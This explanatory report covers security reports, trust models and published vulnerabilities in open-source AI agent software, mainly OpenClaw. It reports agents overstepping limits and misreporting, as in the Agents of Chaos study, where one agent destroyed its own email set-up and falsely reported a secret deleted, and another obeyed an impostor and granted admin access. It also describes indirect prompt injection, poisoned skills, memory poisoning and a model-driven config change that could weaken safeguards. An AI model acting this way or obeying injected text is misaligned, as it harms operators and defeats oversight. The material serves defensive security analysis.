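# Security Reports, Vulnerabilities and Hardening in Open-Source AI Agent Software with System Access

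## Agent software with system access and the life of a security report

Agent software lets a large language model act on a computer through tools such as a shell, a file system or a web browser. Unlike a chatbot without tools, which can only produce text, an agent with a shell can delete files, install programs and read whatever its user account can read. People usually give it tasks in ordinary sentences, often from a phone. Several widely used agents are open source, so anyone can read their code, change it and look for mistakes.

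Some of those mistakes are vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program's design or code that lets someone cross a trust boundary, where the program should check data or requests because one side deserves less trust than the other. Agents have the same kinds of flaw as other programs. In a traditional application the code determines what happens, but in an agent the model's output can also make the program run a command or open a file, as Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) point out in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*. An attacker can therefore target either the code or the text that the model reads.

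### OpenClaw and comparable agents

OpenClaw is a personal assistant that runs on its user's own machine and takes requests through WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord and other chat services. The developer Peter Steinberger started it in Vienna as a weekend project and released it in November 2025 as Clawdbot. He renamed it Moltbot in January 2026 after a trademark dispute, then OpenClaw on 29 January. In February he joined OpenAI. Mijares Torres (2026), in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised that the project would be housed in a foundation and that OpenAI would continue to support it. The foundation now exists, and OpenClaw's mid-2026 announcement describes it as an American non-profit with full-time staff, with Steinberger still making the technical decisions.

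The project is very large and changes fast. By 26 August 2026, it had about 388,000 stars (users' bookmarks), 81,000 forks (copies of the code) and more than 80,000 recorded changes on GitHub, which hosts its code, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026). Version 2026.8.1, which the project calls 2.0, took in more than 16,000 proposed code changes from 933 contributors, which TechSpot (2026) put at roughly half of everything the project had ever merged. Suwansathit and colleagues note that OpenClaw became popular before it had a mature process for handling security reports, which helps to explain why its public record is so long.

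Other open-source agents have comparable reach. OpenCode is a terminal coding agent that reads and edits a software project's files and runs shell commands to build and test it. Paperclip is a server that assigns tasks to several agents, starts them, and tracks their work and its cost. Hermes Agent, from the AI company Nous Research, is the closest to OpenClaw in design. Nous Research's *Gateway Internals* describes the long-running process that connects Hermes Agent to more than 20 messaging platforms. Nous Research's *Agent Loop Internals* describes the core program, which assembles the prompt, calls the model, and carries out the model's tool calls.

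### One request, from chat message to moved files

Suppose the operator, the person who installed OpenClaw and whose authority it uses, sends it a Telegram message asking it to tidy their Downloads folder. The request is harmless, but it passes through every point where something could go wrong. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* recommends that operators consider those points in order, starting with who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and finally the language model, which they should assume someone will manage to manipulate.

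The message first reaches a channel adapter, the code that connects OpenClaw to one chat service. The adapter checks the sender against an allowlist, a list of permitted senders. If the operator has chosen the "pairing" setting, a stranger who writes to the agent receives an eight-character code that expires after an hour, and OpenClaw does not process the message until the operator approves the request. According to OpenClaw's *Pairing*, approval covers only direct messages, not group chats, and does not normally make the sender an owner, who may change the configuration and approve commands. However, if a new installation has no owner, the first person the operator approves from the command line becomes one. This step relies on the sender's identity as Telegram reports it. That identity matters because everyone who can message an agent with tools shares the authority of those tools.

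The adapter sends the message to the gateway, the central process that holds the connections to all chat services, authenticates whatever connects to it, and passes messages between chat, model and tools. By default it listens only on an address internal to its machine, which other computers cannot reach directly. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* describes the checks on everything else that connects: the desktop app, the browser interface, and the "nodes" (paired phones or computers on which the agent can also act). In the usual set-up, each presents a shared token or password together with a device identity. A new device needs approval, though the gateway can grant it automatically to a program on the same machine.

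The gateway then works out which session, or ongoing conversation, the tidying request belongs to and adds it to that session's queue, so that two runs cannot interfere with each other. The session's key is used only for routing and does not prove who is making the request. Once a person has authenticated as an operator, the gateway trusts that person across the whole installation, so OpenClaw supports one operator per gateway, or a team whose members trust each other. Teams can assign roles that limit what each member's connection may do, but the project describes these as guardrails for collaboration, not as a way to keep hostile users apart. Mutual trust has mattered more since version 2.0, which, as InfoQ (2026) reported, lets several people join the same session and hand tasks to each other.

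Next, the agent runtime, which handles the exchange with the model, assembles the context, meaning all the text the model will read before it answers. According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, the context includes a base prompt, background files, settings for the particular run and the instructions of installed skills. A skill is an installable package of instructions, sometimes with code, that extends the agent. Suwansathit and colleagues found that the runtime treats a skill as a source of trusted instructions, with the same standing as the operator. The context also includes the earlier conversation, followed by the new message.

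All of this reaches the model as text, and the model can't reliably tell the operator's wishes from the other text around them. Prompt injection exploits that weakness with text from an untrusted source that the model treats as an instruction. In the indirect form, which *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) describes, the attacker hides the instruction in a web page, an email, a document or a tool's output and waits for the agent to read it, without ever writing to the agent directly. An agent sorting a Downloads folder, for example, could read such an instruction when it opens a saved web page to decide where the page belongs.

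OpenClaw's response is not to trust the model. One of the project's advisories, as copied in OSV (2026), a database of flaws in open-source software, says the model "is not a trusted principal". A principal is a party whose requests carry their own authority. This rule is hard to apply because the later steps receive only the model's request, which does not show whether the operator's message or a sentence in a downloaded file prompted it.

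The model cannot move a file directly. It answers with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments; here the first call probably asks for a list of the folder's contents. The operator's tool policy determines which tools the agent has. OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated* gives the main rules: a denial always takes precedence, and if the operator has written a list of allowed tools, OpenClaw blocks all others. The policy matches tools by name and does not check what a shell command does. The operator needs to understand this, because blocking the tools for writing and editing files does not make the agent read-only if the shell is still available, since shell commands can write files too.

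The list of files goes back into the context, the model reads it and makes its next call, and the loop repeats until the model replies. Untrusted text can therefore enter on any turn, well after the adapter has checked the sender.

Say the model now asks for a shell command that creates some subfolders and moves the files into them. If the command is to run on a real machine, the command policy applies. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes a range of modes:

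- refuse every command;
- run only the commands on an allowlist;
- run those and ask a person about the rest;
- run those and let a reviewing program allow the rest, refuse them or pass them on to a person;
- run everything.

An approval is permission that the person or the reviewing program must give before an action runs. If a command requires a prompt and nobody is there to answer it, OpenClaw refuses the command unless the operator has configured it otherwise. On a paired device, an approval covers one exact command in one working directory, so permission to move certain files does not extend to others.

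By default, however, commands on the operator's own machine run in the last mode on the list, which has no prompts, so a standard installation does the tidying without asking. The project calls this intentional for a single trusted operator, and it presents approvals as protection against accidents, not as a barrier between users who distrust each other. Convenience explains much of the choice. According to GitHub's interview with the maintainers, users complained about tighter restrictions on the agent's workspace, while looser ones could expose the project to security incidents.

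Finally, the command runs, either directly on the host machine or in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, processes and networks a program can reach. OpenClaw leaves sandboxing off by default. On the host, a command can access any file or process that the account running it can, and no further safeguard stops a mistake that got past the earlier checks.

With sandboxing on, tools run by default inside a Docker container, a closed-off environment with its own view of the file system. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, in its spring 2026 version, describes a container with its own workspace, no network connection and no access to the host's environment variables, where programs often keep passwords and keys. The Downloads folder is outside that workspace, so a sandboxed agent could not tidy it until the operator mounted it into the container. A mount allows writing unless the operator marks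 it read-only. Useful work tends to require such openings, and each one reduces the protection. The gateway stays outside the container on the host, and a setting called "elevated" lets chosen senders run commands outside an ordinary sandbox. The project calls the arrangement "not a perfect security boundary", which seems fair. Safety now depends on Docker and how the operator has configured it, rather than on the command.

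When the files are in place, the model writes a short answer and the gateway sends it back through the Telegram adapter.

### From private report to updated installation

Suppose a researcher discovers that someone the operator never approved can still make the agent act on a message. In a post on OpenClaw's blog, Steinberger recalls how the project used to handle such a discovery: "stop everything, reproduce, inspect, patch, disclose, ship." Most open-source projects follow some version of that sequence.

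Researchers first report a flaw privately, because a public report would show attackers the method before users have a remedy. Under OpenClaw's *Security Policy*, in a version from March 2026 or earlier, they send the report to the code repository that contains the flaw, or to a security mailbox if they are unsure which repository that is. The report should include a title, a severity assessment, the impact, the affected component, technical steps to reproduce the flaw, a demonstration of the harm, the test environment and advice on a remedy. Reports that lack the steps, the demonstration or the advice go to the back of the queue.

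On GitHub, a private report takes the form of a draft advisory, a structured record of a reported flaw that may stay private, become public, or be closed as invalid. GitHub gives each advisory an identifier that begins with GHSA, for GitHub Security Advisory, and people also call the advisory itself a GHSA. A GHSA number alone shows that somebody filed a report, but not that the report was correct.

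A maintainer next tries to reproduce the flaw by following the researcher's steps on a test installation. In the invented case, the maintainer sends a message from an unapproved account and watches whether the agent acts. Reproducing the flaw is much faster if the report identifies the responsible file, function and lines of code. OpenClaw requests these details in its policy from anyone who wants a quick answer.

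Reproducing a report confirms what the software does. Maintainers then decide whether that behaviour is a vulnerability by comparing it with the project's trust model, a written statement of whom the project trusts and which boundaries it promises to enforce. They also check whether anyone has already reported the same flaw. If they accept the report, they assign a severity, which measures how much harm the flaw could do if exploited. Projects often express severity as a number from 0 to 10 using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS).

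A developer then writes a patch, a code change that removes the flaw, ideally with an automatic test that fails if the flaw returns. In an open-source project, anyone can usually see the patch as soon as it enters the main code. Users may have to wait some time to install it, until the maintainers publish a release, which is a numbered version of the whole program. OpenClaw's version numbers follow the calendar, so 2026.8.1 belongs to August 2026. Steinberger used to make the releases alone but now shares the job with an employee of the foundation, and each release goes through scripted checks and a sign-off.

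The advisory normally comes out with the release or soon after it, because it needs to name a version that is safe to install. OpenClaw's published advisories typically give the first fixed version, the code change that contains the fix, and the severity with a reason for it. The flaw may also receive a CVE number, which identifies it in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the international catalogue of publicly known vulnerabilities. The advisory and the catalogue entry refer to each other. In GCVE's *CVE-2026-32897* (2026), for example, an entry for an OpenClaw flaw, the security company VulnCheck links to the project's GHSA and to the patch, and adds a standard code for the type of mistake.

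None of this protects anyone who has not updated. OpenClaw runs on its users' own machines, so each operator has to install the new version, whereas a company that runs a web service can repair it for all its customers at once. Updating is fairly easy, and an owner can start it from a chat message, but it may still require some work. Version 2026.8.1, for instance, deactivated the "always allow" permissions that earlier versions had saved without tying them to a particular directory, and operators who relied on them had to grant them again. Meanwhile, anyone, including an attacker, can look up the affected versions in the public advisory.

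## What counts as a vulnerability when software is built to run commands

In agent software, a vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone breach a boundary the developers have promised the software will enforce. If a stranger can make a photo viewer run commands, the viewer has a vulnerability, because nobody meant it to run any. An agent is built to run commands, so whether it has a vulnerability depends on who caused the command to run and whether the developers had promised that the software would stop that person.

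Other problems can do as much damage without meeting this definition. Some reports describe intended behaviour. For example, an owner can tell OpenClaw to save an exported conversation anywhere on the machine. People have reported this as privilege escalation, although the project already trusts the owner with the machine. In other cases, the operator has chosen an unsafe configuration. Many of OpenClaw's riskiest settings have names that begin with "dangerously", and several of these let a chat channel identify people by name. An impostor could exploit this, but the software is doing what the operator asked, and the remedy is to change the setting back.

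A hardening measure is missing when an extra protection would help but the existing boundaries hold without it. According to OpenClaw's May 2026 documentation, for example, the allowlist controls who may trigger the agent, but by default the model also receives quoted messages and earlier parts of a thread, including text from people not on the list. An optional setting filters out such text. The project treats reports about the default as hardening findings because those people still cannot trigger the agent themselves.

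Finally, the model can make a mistake. If it misunderstands a request to tidy a folder and deletes the folder instead, every check may still have worked correctly. Mistakes caused by an attacker's text are harder to classify.

How a problem is labeled affects what happens next. A vulnerability normally gets an advisory, a hardening change may arrive in an ordinary release without any warning, and an unsafe configuration remains until the operator notices it.

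### The promises in SECURITY.md

OpenClaw sets out its promises in its documentation and in SECURITY.md, the policy file stored with its code. In his post on OpenClaw's blog, Steinberger writes that the project needed "a triage tool, not a magical sandbox", and that maintainers can cite the file when they close bad reports. They have closed as invalid more than half of the reports they received through April 2026.

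The policy describes a personal assistant with one trusted operator and possibly many agents. Under the policy, anyone who authenticates to the gateway or can change OpenClaw's files on the host counts as trusted. So does any plugin the operator has installed. Plugins are extensions that run inside the gateway's own process.

According to OpenClaw's longest version of the policy, the boundaries come from trust in the host and its configuration, authentication, tool policy, sandboxing and approvals. A valid report must show that someone got past one of them, for instance by loading a plugin without authenticating or by escaping the sandbox. Although the project presents approvals mainly as protection against accidents, it accepts reports of commands that bypass them. It rejects a report if the only problem is that an approval did not account for everything the approved script might later load.

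The same version has eighteen exclusions. The most important are:

- exposing OpenClaw to the public internet, or using it in ways the documentation advises against;
- sharing one gateway among people who do not trust each other;
- prompt injection that bypasses no policy, authentication or sandbox boundary;
- attacks that require write access to OpenClaw's local state, including the agent's memory files;
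- harmful actions by a plugin that the operator installed;
- commands that run on the host because the sandbox is off;
- the effects of settings marked as dangerous.

The broadest exclusion covers use against the documentation's advice, because a new warning can put a whole group of reports out of scope. Maintainers can still fix some excluded problems. For example, the policy says that they may fix crashes caused by an operator's own settings and treat this as hardening.

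OpenClaw's list originally had only three exclusions: public internet exposure, use against the documentation's advice, and "Prompt injection attacks", with no qualification. By release 2026.2.22, OpenClaw had added shared gateways and attacks that need write access to local state, and it still excluded every prompt injection. It then narrowed that exclusion to "prompt-injection-only attacks" that do not bypass another boundary, and stated that the model is not a trusted principal. In later versions, OpenClaw made clear that sandboxing is off by default and listed host commands run without a sandbox as expected behaviour. It then excluded reports that show only what an installed plugin can do.

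The list of exclusions therefore grew, although the exclusion for prompt injection became narrower. The narrowing matters because attackers can use injected text to exploit an ordinary flaw in the code, and the original wording would have let a maintainer close such a report without looking at the code. Maintainers do not seem to have applied it that strictly. An advisory in GitLab's database that refers to release 2026.2.13 describes how someone could, without authenticating, insert text of their choosing into the gateway's logs. It lists the harm as a higher risk of indirect prompt injection if a model later reads those logs.

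OpenClaw also broadened its description of who belongs to the trusted group. In May, its documentation described one trusted operator per gateway, although it already accepted an agent shared within a company if everyone using it belonged to the same trust boundary. By July, OpenClaw described that boundary as "a single operator, or a team whose members trust each other" and listed group chats among the supported uses. It still does not promise to protect people within the boundary from one another.

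OpenClaw's trust page, which describes the project's security programme, seems to contradict SECURITY.md. It says that "Nothing is out of scope" and lists components the programme covers, including the mobile apps, third-party plugins and the ClawHub marketplace for skills. The two texts are compatible if the trust page defines where the project looks for risks and SECURITY.md defines which reports count as vulnerabilities. But a researcher who had read only the trust page could be surprised if the project rejected a report about a malicious plugin.

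### Testing the definition

In his post, Steinberger mocks a type of report that he summarises as "the agent runs commands, therefore RCE". RCE, or remote code execution, means running programs of your choice on someone else's computer over a network. In most software it is among the worst findings. OpenClaw's documentation uses the same phrase for an intended feature, since an operator who pairs a Mac with the gateway can run commands on it from elsewhere. The reports Steinberger mocks don't show that an unauthorised person could give the agent a command. If an unpaired device, or a sender the operator never approved, can make a command run, the report describes a real vulnerability.

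Another common kind of report assumes that the attacker already has the gateway's access token. The gateway uses this token to recognise operators, so anyone who has it can do whatever an operator can, including run commands. Any flaw would be in how the attacker got the token. If OpenClaw leaked it to a website, for example, that leak would be the vulnerability. It also matters how much access a credential is meant to give. OpenClaw's shared token gives full access by design, but some connections have narrower rights. Steinberger's examples of real vulnerabilities the project has fixed include a bug that widened a connection's rights when it reconnected.

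The third case, GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr, starts with a manipulated model and still counts as a vulnerability (GitHub Advisory Database, *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*, 2026). OpenClaw has a tool that lets the model change the gateway's configuration, and a guard was supposed to stop it from changing sensitive settings. The guard used a denylist, a list of forbidden settings that developers maintained by hand. The list fell behind as OpenClaw gained new settings, and the model could change any setting missing from it.

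Some of the unprotected settings controlled command execution, network connections, credential forwarding and the operator's own policies. Injected text could therefore have led the model to weaken the boundaries meant to contain it, and the changes could have survived a restart. Version 2026.4.23 replaced the denylist with an allowlist. The model may now change only a few settings for prompts, models and when the agent responds to mentions, and the software refuses any other change before the request reaches the gateway.

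The maintainers had a reason to rate the severity lower, since only an owner's session could use the tool. They kept it at "high" because the model is not a trusted principal and the guard was the explicit boundary between the model and the operator. The advisory's CVSS ratings give a score of 8.8 out of 10. The vulnerability was a gap in a check that OpenClaw had promised, and prompt injection was only the means of exploiting it.

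The last case is an agent shared by people who do not trust each other. Suppose everyone in a company's Slack workspace can message one agent. According to the May documentation, any permitted sender may be able to extract sensitive files that the agent can read. By default, OpenClaw also lets any agent outside a sandbox read and search every session on the gateway, including other users' transcripts. The project regards none of this as a vulnerability and tells such users to run separate gateways, preferably on separate machines or at least under separate user accounts.

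A colleague who reads someone else's private transcript does real harm, but under the project's definition there is no vulnerability to fix. A much-discussed experiment tested this kind of shared setup.

### Agents of Chaos

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week study in February 2026 in which twenty AI researchers interacted with six OpenClaw agents. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each ran continuously on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the researchers' personal ones, and had a shell, a lasting memory and access to Discord, a chat service. At least most of the agents also had an email account. Each agent had an owner, but other people could also write to it, and the team encouraged them to try to break it.

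They often succeeded. One agent gave a researcher who was not its owner a list of 124 emails and then the text of nine of them. Another refused to reveal a social security number in an email but disclosed it when asked to forward the whole message. In a third incident, an agent that had been asked to keep a secret eventually destroyed its own local email set-up to protect it, then reported the secret deleted while the message was still on the email provider's server.

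Impersonation produced the most serious result. When a researcher took the owner's display name in a channel where the agent already knew them, the agent checked the account's permanent identifier and detected the mismatch. In a new private channel, it accepted the name, deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and gave the impostor administrative access. The paper suggests including the owner's permanent identifier in the agent's instructions as a partial remedy.

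Other attacks failed. One agent decoded disguised instructions that it was supposed to pass on to other agents, and refused to spread them. Another refused to alter stored emails directly, despite repeated attempts to persuade it. Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that certain failures can happen, which takes only one example of each, and did not try to measure how often agents fail.

Few of these incidents would qualify as vulnerabilities under SECURITY.md. Even the impersonation probably would not, although it looks like an authentication failure. The model had itself inferred who the owner was from a name and a tone of voice. OpenClaw's trust model bars non-owners only from a small set of tools and commands. Anyone who can message the agent may use its other tools, which can be enough to delete its files.

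Steinberger objected strongly to the study in the same post on OpenClaw's blog. He says the researchers ran the agents with administrator rights, disabled guardrails, broad shell access and no sandboxing, then presented the results as what users get "out of the box". He argues that anyone who shares an agent also shares its tools: "That is the design, not a hidden auth bug." He adds that the researchers later acknowledged the disabled guardrails in the paper, but the headlines did not change. One press article, Tangermann's *OpenClaw Bots Are a Security Disaster*, introduced the study as evidence of serious security concerns about the technology itself.

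The paper supports part of his complaint. Its February version already disclosed that the team had chosen to give the agents unrestricted shell access, no restrictions on tools, permission to edit their own instructions and, in some cases, administrator rights. It did not say plainly that these choices departed from OpenClaw's recommendations. The later web version says the set-up did not follow OpenClaw's security advice, contrasts the access with the default settings, and calls the result "a homebrewed multi-agent & multi-user system". But when it discusses who was to blame for the lost email set-up, its list of candidates includes "the framework developers who gave the agent unrestricted shell access", although by the paper's own account the researchers had given it that access.

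However, Steinberger overstates how much the setup differed from a normal installation. OpenClaw leaves its own sandbox off by default, and the virtual machines separated the agents from personal computers more thoroughly than many home installations would. It is less clear how far the shell access departed from the defaults of the time. According to the trust page, OpenClaw refuses commands outside an allowlist unless the user approves them, but according to the documentation from May, host commands run without approval. The clear departures were the administrator rights and, above all, letting outsiders talk to the agents.

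The study is therefore weak evidence about one careful person using OpenClaw alone, but good evidence about what can happen when an agent takes messages from people who do not trust each other, and about how poorly a model does when it alone decides who is in charge. Both points are consistent with OpenClaw's documentation.

### Is prompt injection alone a vulnerability?

Nobody in this dispute thinks prompt injection is harmless. OpenClaw's trust page puts it first among the risks of AI agents, and the project's roadmap includes ways of detecting it. They disagree about whether it is a flaw in the agent software when it gets past no other check. The project's position amounts to the following argument:

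1. A vulnerability in software is the breach of a boundary that the software promises to enforce.
2. OpenClaw does not promise that the model will obey only the operator.
3. Text that manipulates the model changes what the model asks for, but leaves the promised boundaries in place.
4. Prompt injection alone is therefore not a vulnerability in OpenClaw.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, so any objection has to target one of them.

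The problem with the first premise is that developers write the promises, so a project can reduce its number of vulnerabilities by promising less, without making its users any safer. MITRE (2026), an American non-profit research organisation that catalogues attacks on AI systems, describes a researcher's demonstration in which a poisoned OpenClaw skill was downloaded more than 4,000 times within an hour. MITRE observes that such a skill can "ask" the system to compromise itself and does not need to "break" it. An operator whose passwords are stolen this way is harmed even if every boundary held.

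Maintainers need a fixed standard for what counts as a vulnerability. Without one, every report that an agent with a shell can run shell commands would be valid, and the serious reports would be harder to find. Publishing the standard also lets people see which protections the software doesn't offer. The standard seems sound as a rule for sorting reports, but it is a poor measure of safety, because a product could have no known vulnerabilities and still be dangerous to use.

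The second premise rests on the model's inability to tell instructions from other text, a limitation OpenClaw's critics also recognise. Shapira and colleagues call prompt injection "a structural feature of these systems rather than a fixable bug". If they are right, no developer could honestly promise a model that follows only its operator's instructions.

A developer might still promise some resistance to attack. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) tested several agents with 30 cases for each of five places where they keep guidance, including their instructions, memory and skills. Attacks on OpenClaw and Nanobot, a similar agent, succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time on average in both parts of the test. The averages for NemoClaw, which puts more emphasis on security, were 56.2 and 50.9 per cent. The rate for the coding agent Claude Code, which could do noticeably less, was lower but still above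 20 per cent. The program around the model seems to make some difference, but these figures do not isolate its effect, because Claude Code ran with its own supplier's models and NemoClaw had no results for Gemini. The gap between OpenClaw and NemoClaw is also too small to support a reliable promise.

A more practical objection is that people use agents in ways the trust model excludes. *Agents of Chaos* did so deliberately, but other people do it because a shared assistant is useful. Steinberger writes that companies now run OpenClaw in production, and that most of the hardening work addresses multi-user threats that most people never encounter. A trust model protects only those who know about it and follow it. In a case study on OpenClaw, IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, points to the software's "limited built-in security controls" and tells users to be ready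 to add guardrails themselves, which some will not do.

This weakens the idea that publishing the limits settles who is responsible, though the second premise is still true because OpenClaw does not make the promise. A project that knows many users will go beyond those limits can reasonably be expected to make that harder, or at least to warn users when they do. OpenClaw's security audit already does some of this by flagging risky settings, but an operator has to run it.

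The third premise is the weakest because it assumes that there are boundaries limiting the damage the model can do. That is largely true when the sandbox is on and the tool policy is strict. Injected text can still make the model request harmful actions, but the software will block many of them. The default settings include neither an approval prompt nor a sandbox. The project designed them for a single trusted operator, but an operator who trusts themselves has not chosen to trust the author of every web page the agent reads.

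The trust model also has a gap around memory. SECURITY.md treats the agent's memory files as trusted because anyone who can edit them has already crossed the operator's boundary. But the agent edits those files as part of its normal work, directed by a model that is not trusted. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher who was not the owner got an agent to store a link to rules that outsiders could change, without breaking into the machine to edit a memory file. The agent later shared the link with a second agent without being asked. The configuration guard in GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr was meant to stop a manipulated model from changing trusted settings, but the trust model describes no equivalent protection for memory.

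The third premise has odd consequences. If injected text leads an agent to read the operator's private files despite a sandbox that should have prevented it, OpenClaw accepts the report as a vulnerability. On a default installation, nothing blocks the agent from reading the same files, so the report is out of scope even though the operator has lost just as much.

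## Where published flaws lie, and the largest group: mistakes about who may give orders

Suwansathit and colleagues sorted the 470 OpenClaw advisories filed between 31 January and 15 April 2026 by the part of the software where an attacker would encounter the flaw. They also identified the stages of an attack at which each part could be useful. For some flaws, they compared the code before and after the patch to see what mistake the developers had made.

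| Part of OpenClaw | February snapshot | By 15 April | Share in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 40 | 121 | 25.7% |
| Channel adapters | 35 | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command policy | 46 | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch | 40 | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container boundary | 17 | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 7 | 28 | 6.0% |
| Model context | 5 | 11 | 2.3% |
| Others | 0 | 6 | 1.3% |
| Total | 190 | 470 | 100% |

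Tool dispatch is the code that turns the model's tool calls into actions, such as reading a file or opening a web page. Of the six "others", three concern the host's operating system, two concern the connection to the model's supplier, and one concerns messages between agents.

The paper's figures do not all cover the same set of advisories. Its detailed sections often use the February snapshot of 190, so they discuss 35 channel advisories and 40 gateway advisories, while the overview gives 119 and 121. The finer breakdowns, including the thirteen display-name flaws discussed below, cover only the snapshot. Suwansathit and colleagues also call the snapshot the initial coordinated audit, but elsewhere they count 73 advisories in that audit.

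The gateway and the channel adapters together account for 240 advisories, just over half. The gateway also has the most serious ones, with 7 rated critical and 47 rated high. These two parts decide whose connections and messages OpenClaw accepts, so mistakes about who may give orders are likely to appear there. However, the table sorts flaws by location, not type, so 240 is only a rough guide to the number of such mistakes. Some of the gateway's advisories concern ordinary web programming errors, such as letting a page run somebody else's script, and some identity mistakes are in other parts of the program.

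Two other sources support this. The *OpenClaw Security Report* by the security company CertiK, which uses data up to 18 March 2026, counts more than 60 ways around allowlists and more than 280 advisories in total. If each way around an allowlist had its own advisory, this kind of mistake made up about a fifth of the advisories.

The other source, *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026), is a study of public complaints. It started with 358 security-labelled issues from OpenClaw's public tracker and more than 25,000 posts from 13 Reddit forums. Two language models picked out candidate posts, and people then reviewed those posts and all the issues, keeping 180 issues and 162 posts. The researchers gave each report one or more labels from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard list of software mistakes. Of the 521 labels, 184 (35.3 per cent)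 concerned access, meaning who can reach the agent and what they or the agent may do. Exposed data accounted for 18.4 per cent, injection for 16.7 per cent and unsafe execution for 11.7 per cent.

Access is the largest category in both studies, which is encouraging, but the studies measure different things. Akhond and colleagues treat their material as reports of concerns, not confirmed vulnerabilities. Their access category includes gateways that operators left open and agents that did more than their users wanted, and OpenClaw would class many of those as unsafe configuration or model error. One Reddit user, for example, complained that the agent had started sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. Reddit also affects the totals more than its number of posts suggests, because its 162 posts received 329 of the labels, while the 180 issues received 192.

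### What advisory counts cannot show

Counts of advisories depend heavily on how many people are looking for flaws. OpenClaw had 73 by 16 February, gained 150 in the rest of that month and another 247 by mid-April. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) puts the number of published advisories at 602 by 15 May. More researchers had started looking, and the project had become better at handling their reports. The code also changed quickly in those months, but it is unlikely to have become three times as dangerous in the last twelve days of February. The low numbers at the bottom of the table need the same caution. Suwansathit and colleagues attribute them to those parts being new targets, not to a lack of risk.

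The way developers organise code also affects the count. OpenClaw had 15 channel adapters, each with its own code for checking senders, so one misunderstanding could produce a separate advisory for every adapter. If the adapters had shared a single function for this check, the same misunderstanding might have produced only one advisory.

Duplicates add to the confusion. CVE-2026-25253, for example, has two GitHub identifiers. According to GitLab's *GHSA-r2c6-8jc8-g32w* (2026), the second is a withdrawn duplicate that remains online so that old links still work. A tracker that counts identifiers will count this flaw twice. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper that proposes a way to classify agents, notes that public trackers listed somewhat more than 100 OpenClaw advisories while some security vendors gave larger totals because they aggregated the records differently.

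The number of advisories also does not measure the danger to users. One advisory from April concerns how OpenClaw recognised repeated requests from Telnyx, a telephone service. If somebody rewrote a request's signature in an equivalent encoding, the software treated the request as new. The maintainers lowered the severity to "low" because the signature check still worked, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-32288 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026), and version 2026.3.31 contains the fix. This advisory adds as much to the total as one about a stolen master credential. Dangerous configurations usually get no advisory, although CertiK considers them at least as great a risk as errors in the code.

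### Display names on an allowlist

The easiest identity mistake to understand comes from the adapter for Nextcloud Talk, the chat component of a collaboration suite that organisations can host themselves. Every Nextcloud Talk message includes the sender's permanent account ID and display name. The account's owner can change the display name at any time without special rights.

Suppose an operator writes "alice" on the allowlist, meaning the account with that ID. Before the fix, OpenClaw compared "alice" with the sender's ID and, if they differed, with the sender's display name. A match on either was enough. The table shows the result for Alice and for an impostor who has borrowed her name:

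| Sender | Account ID | Display name | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | alice | Alice B. | Accepted | Accepted |
| Impostor | user27 | alice | Accepted | Refused |

The developers had assumed that a display name identifies an account, so anyone with an account on the same Nextcloud server could get past the allowlist for direct messages or rooms and give the agent orders. OSV's *GHSA-r5h9-vjqc-hq3r* (2026) rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10, although it affected only people who had separately installed the Nextcloud Talk plugin.

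Version 2026.2.6 of the plugin fixed the flaw by deleting the second comparison. The function that checks the allowlist no longer receives the display name, so an impostor's choice of name can't affect the result. The fix needed no new check because every message already included the permanent ID, and the first comparison already used it correctly. Anyone an operator had listed by display name loses access until the operator corrects the list.

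Suwansathit and colleagues note that the old function could report a match on an ID or a name, while the patched one can report only an ID match. Any other code that still expects a name match now fails type checking, which makes it harder to bring the mistake back by accident. They also found that OpenClaw's automatic tests had covered name matching all along. The tests passed because the flaw was in what the developers intended the feature to do.

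The Telegram adapter contained a similar mistake. Telegram gives each account a permanent number, and users can also choose a username, which somebody else can claim if they give it up. OpenClaw accepted either on an allowlist, so an operator who had listed a friend's username could admit a stranger who later took it over. This flaw scores 6.9, compared with 9.3 for the Nextcloud one under the same version of the scoring system. The lower score seems reasonable, since an attacker can copy a display name immediately but has to wait for a username to become free.

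Since version 2026.2.14, OpenClaw has accepted only the numbers. Removing username support alone would have locked out contacts whom many operators had listed by username in good faith. According to OSV's *GHSA-mj5r-hh7j-4gxf* (2026), the developers added a warning about old entries to the security audit, along with a repair command that tries to replace each username with its number. Operators should still check the result, because the command can only look up who holds a username now. If the username has already changed hands, the repair could make the wrong person's access permanent.

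Suwansathit and colleagues found thirteen advisories of this type in the February snapshot, including others for Google Chat, Discord, Matrix, Feishu and iMessage. Each adapter's developers had worked from one service's documentation and picked the field easiest for people to read. The researchers argue that a single shared function for identifying senders would have prevented all thirteen. That is probably true, provided somebody had specified in it which field is permanent on each service. At the least, every developer who added an adapter would have had to consider which field was permanent.

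Without such a function, the mistake recurred in a different check. An April advisory, preserved as a withdrawn duplicate in GitLab's *GHSA-5f7h-p83x-5vc2* (2026), reported that the Nextcloud Talk plugin identified permitted rooms by name, which two rooms can share, instead of by each room's stable token. The February patch had removed display names from the check on people but had not changed the check on rooms.

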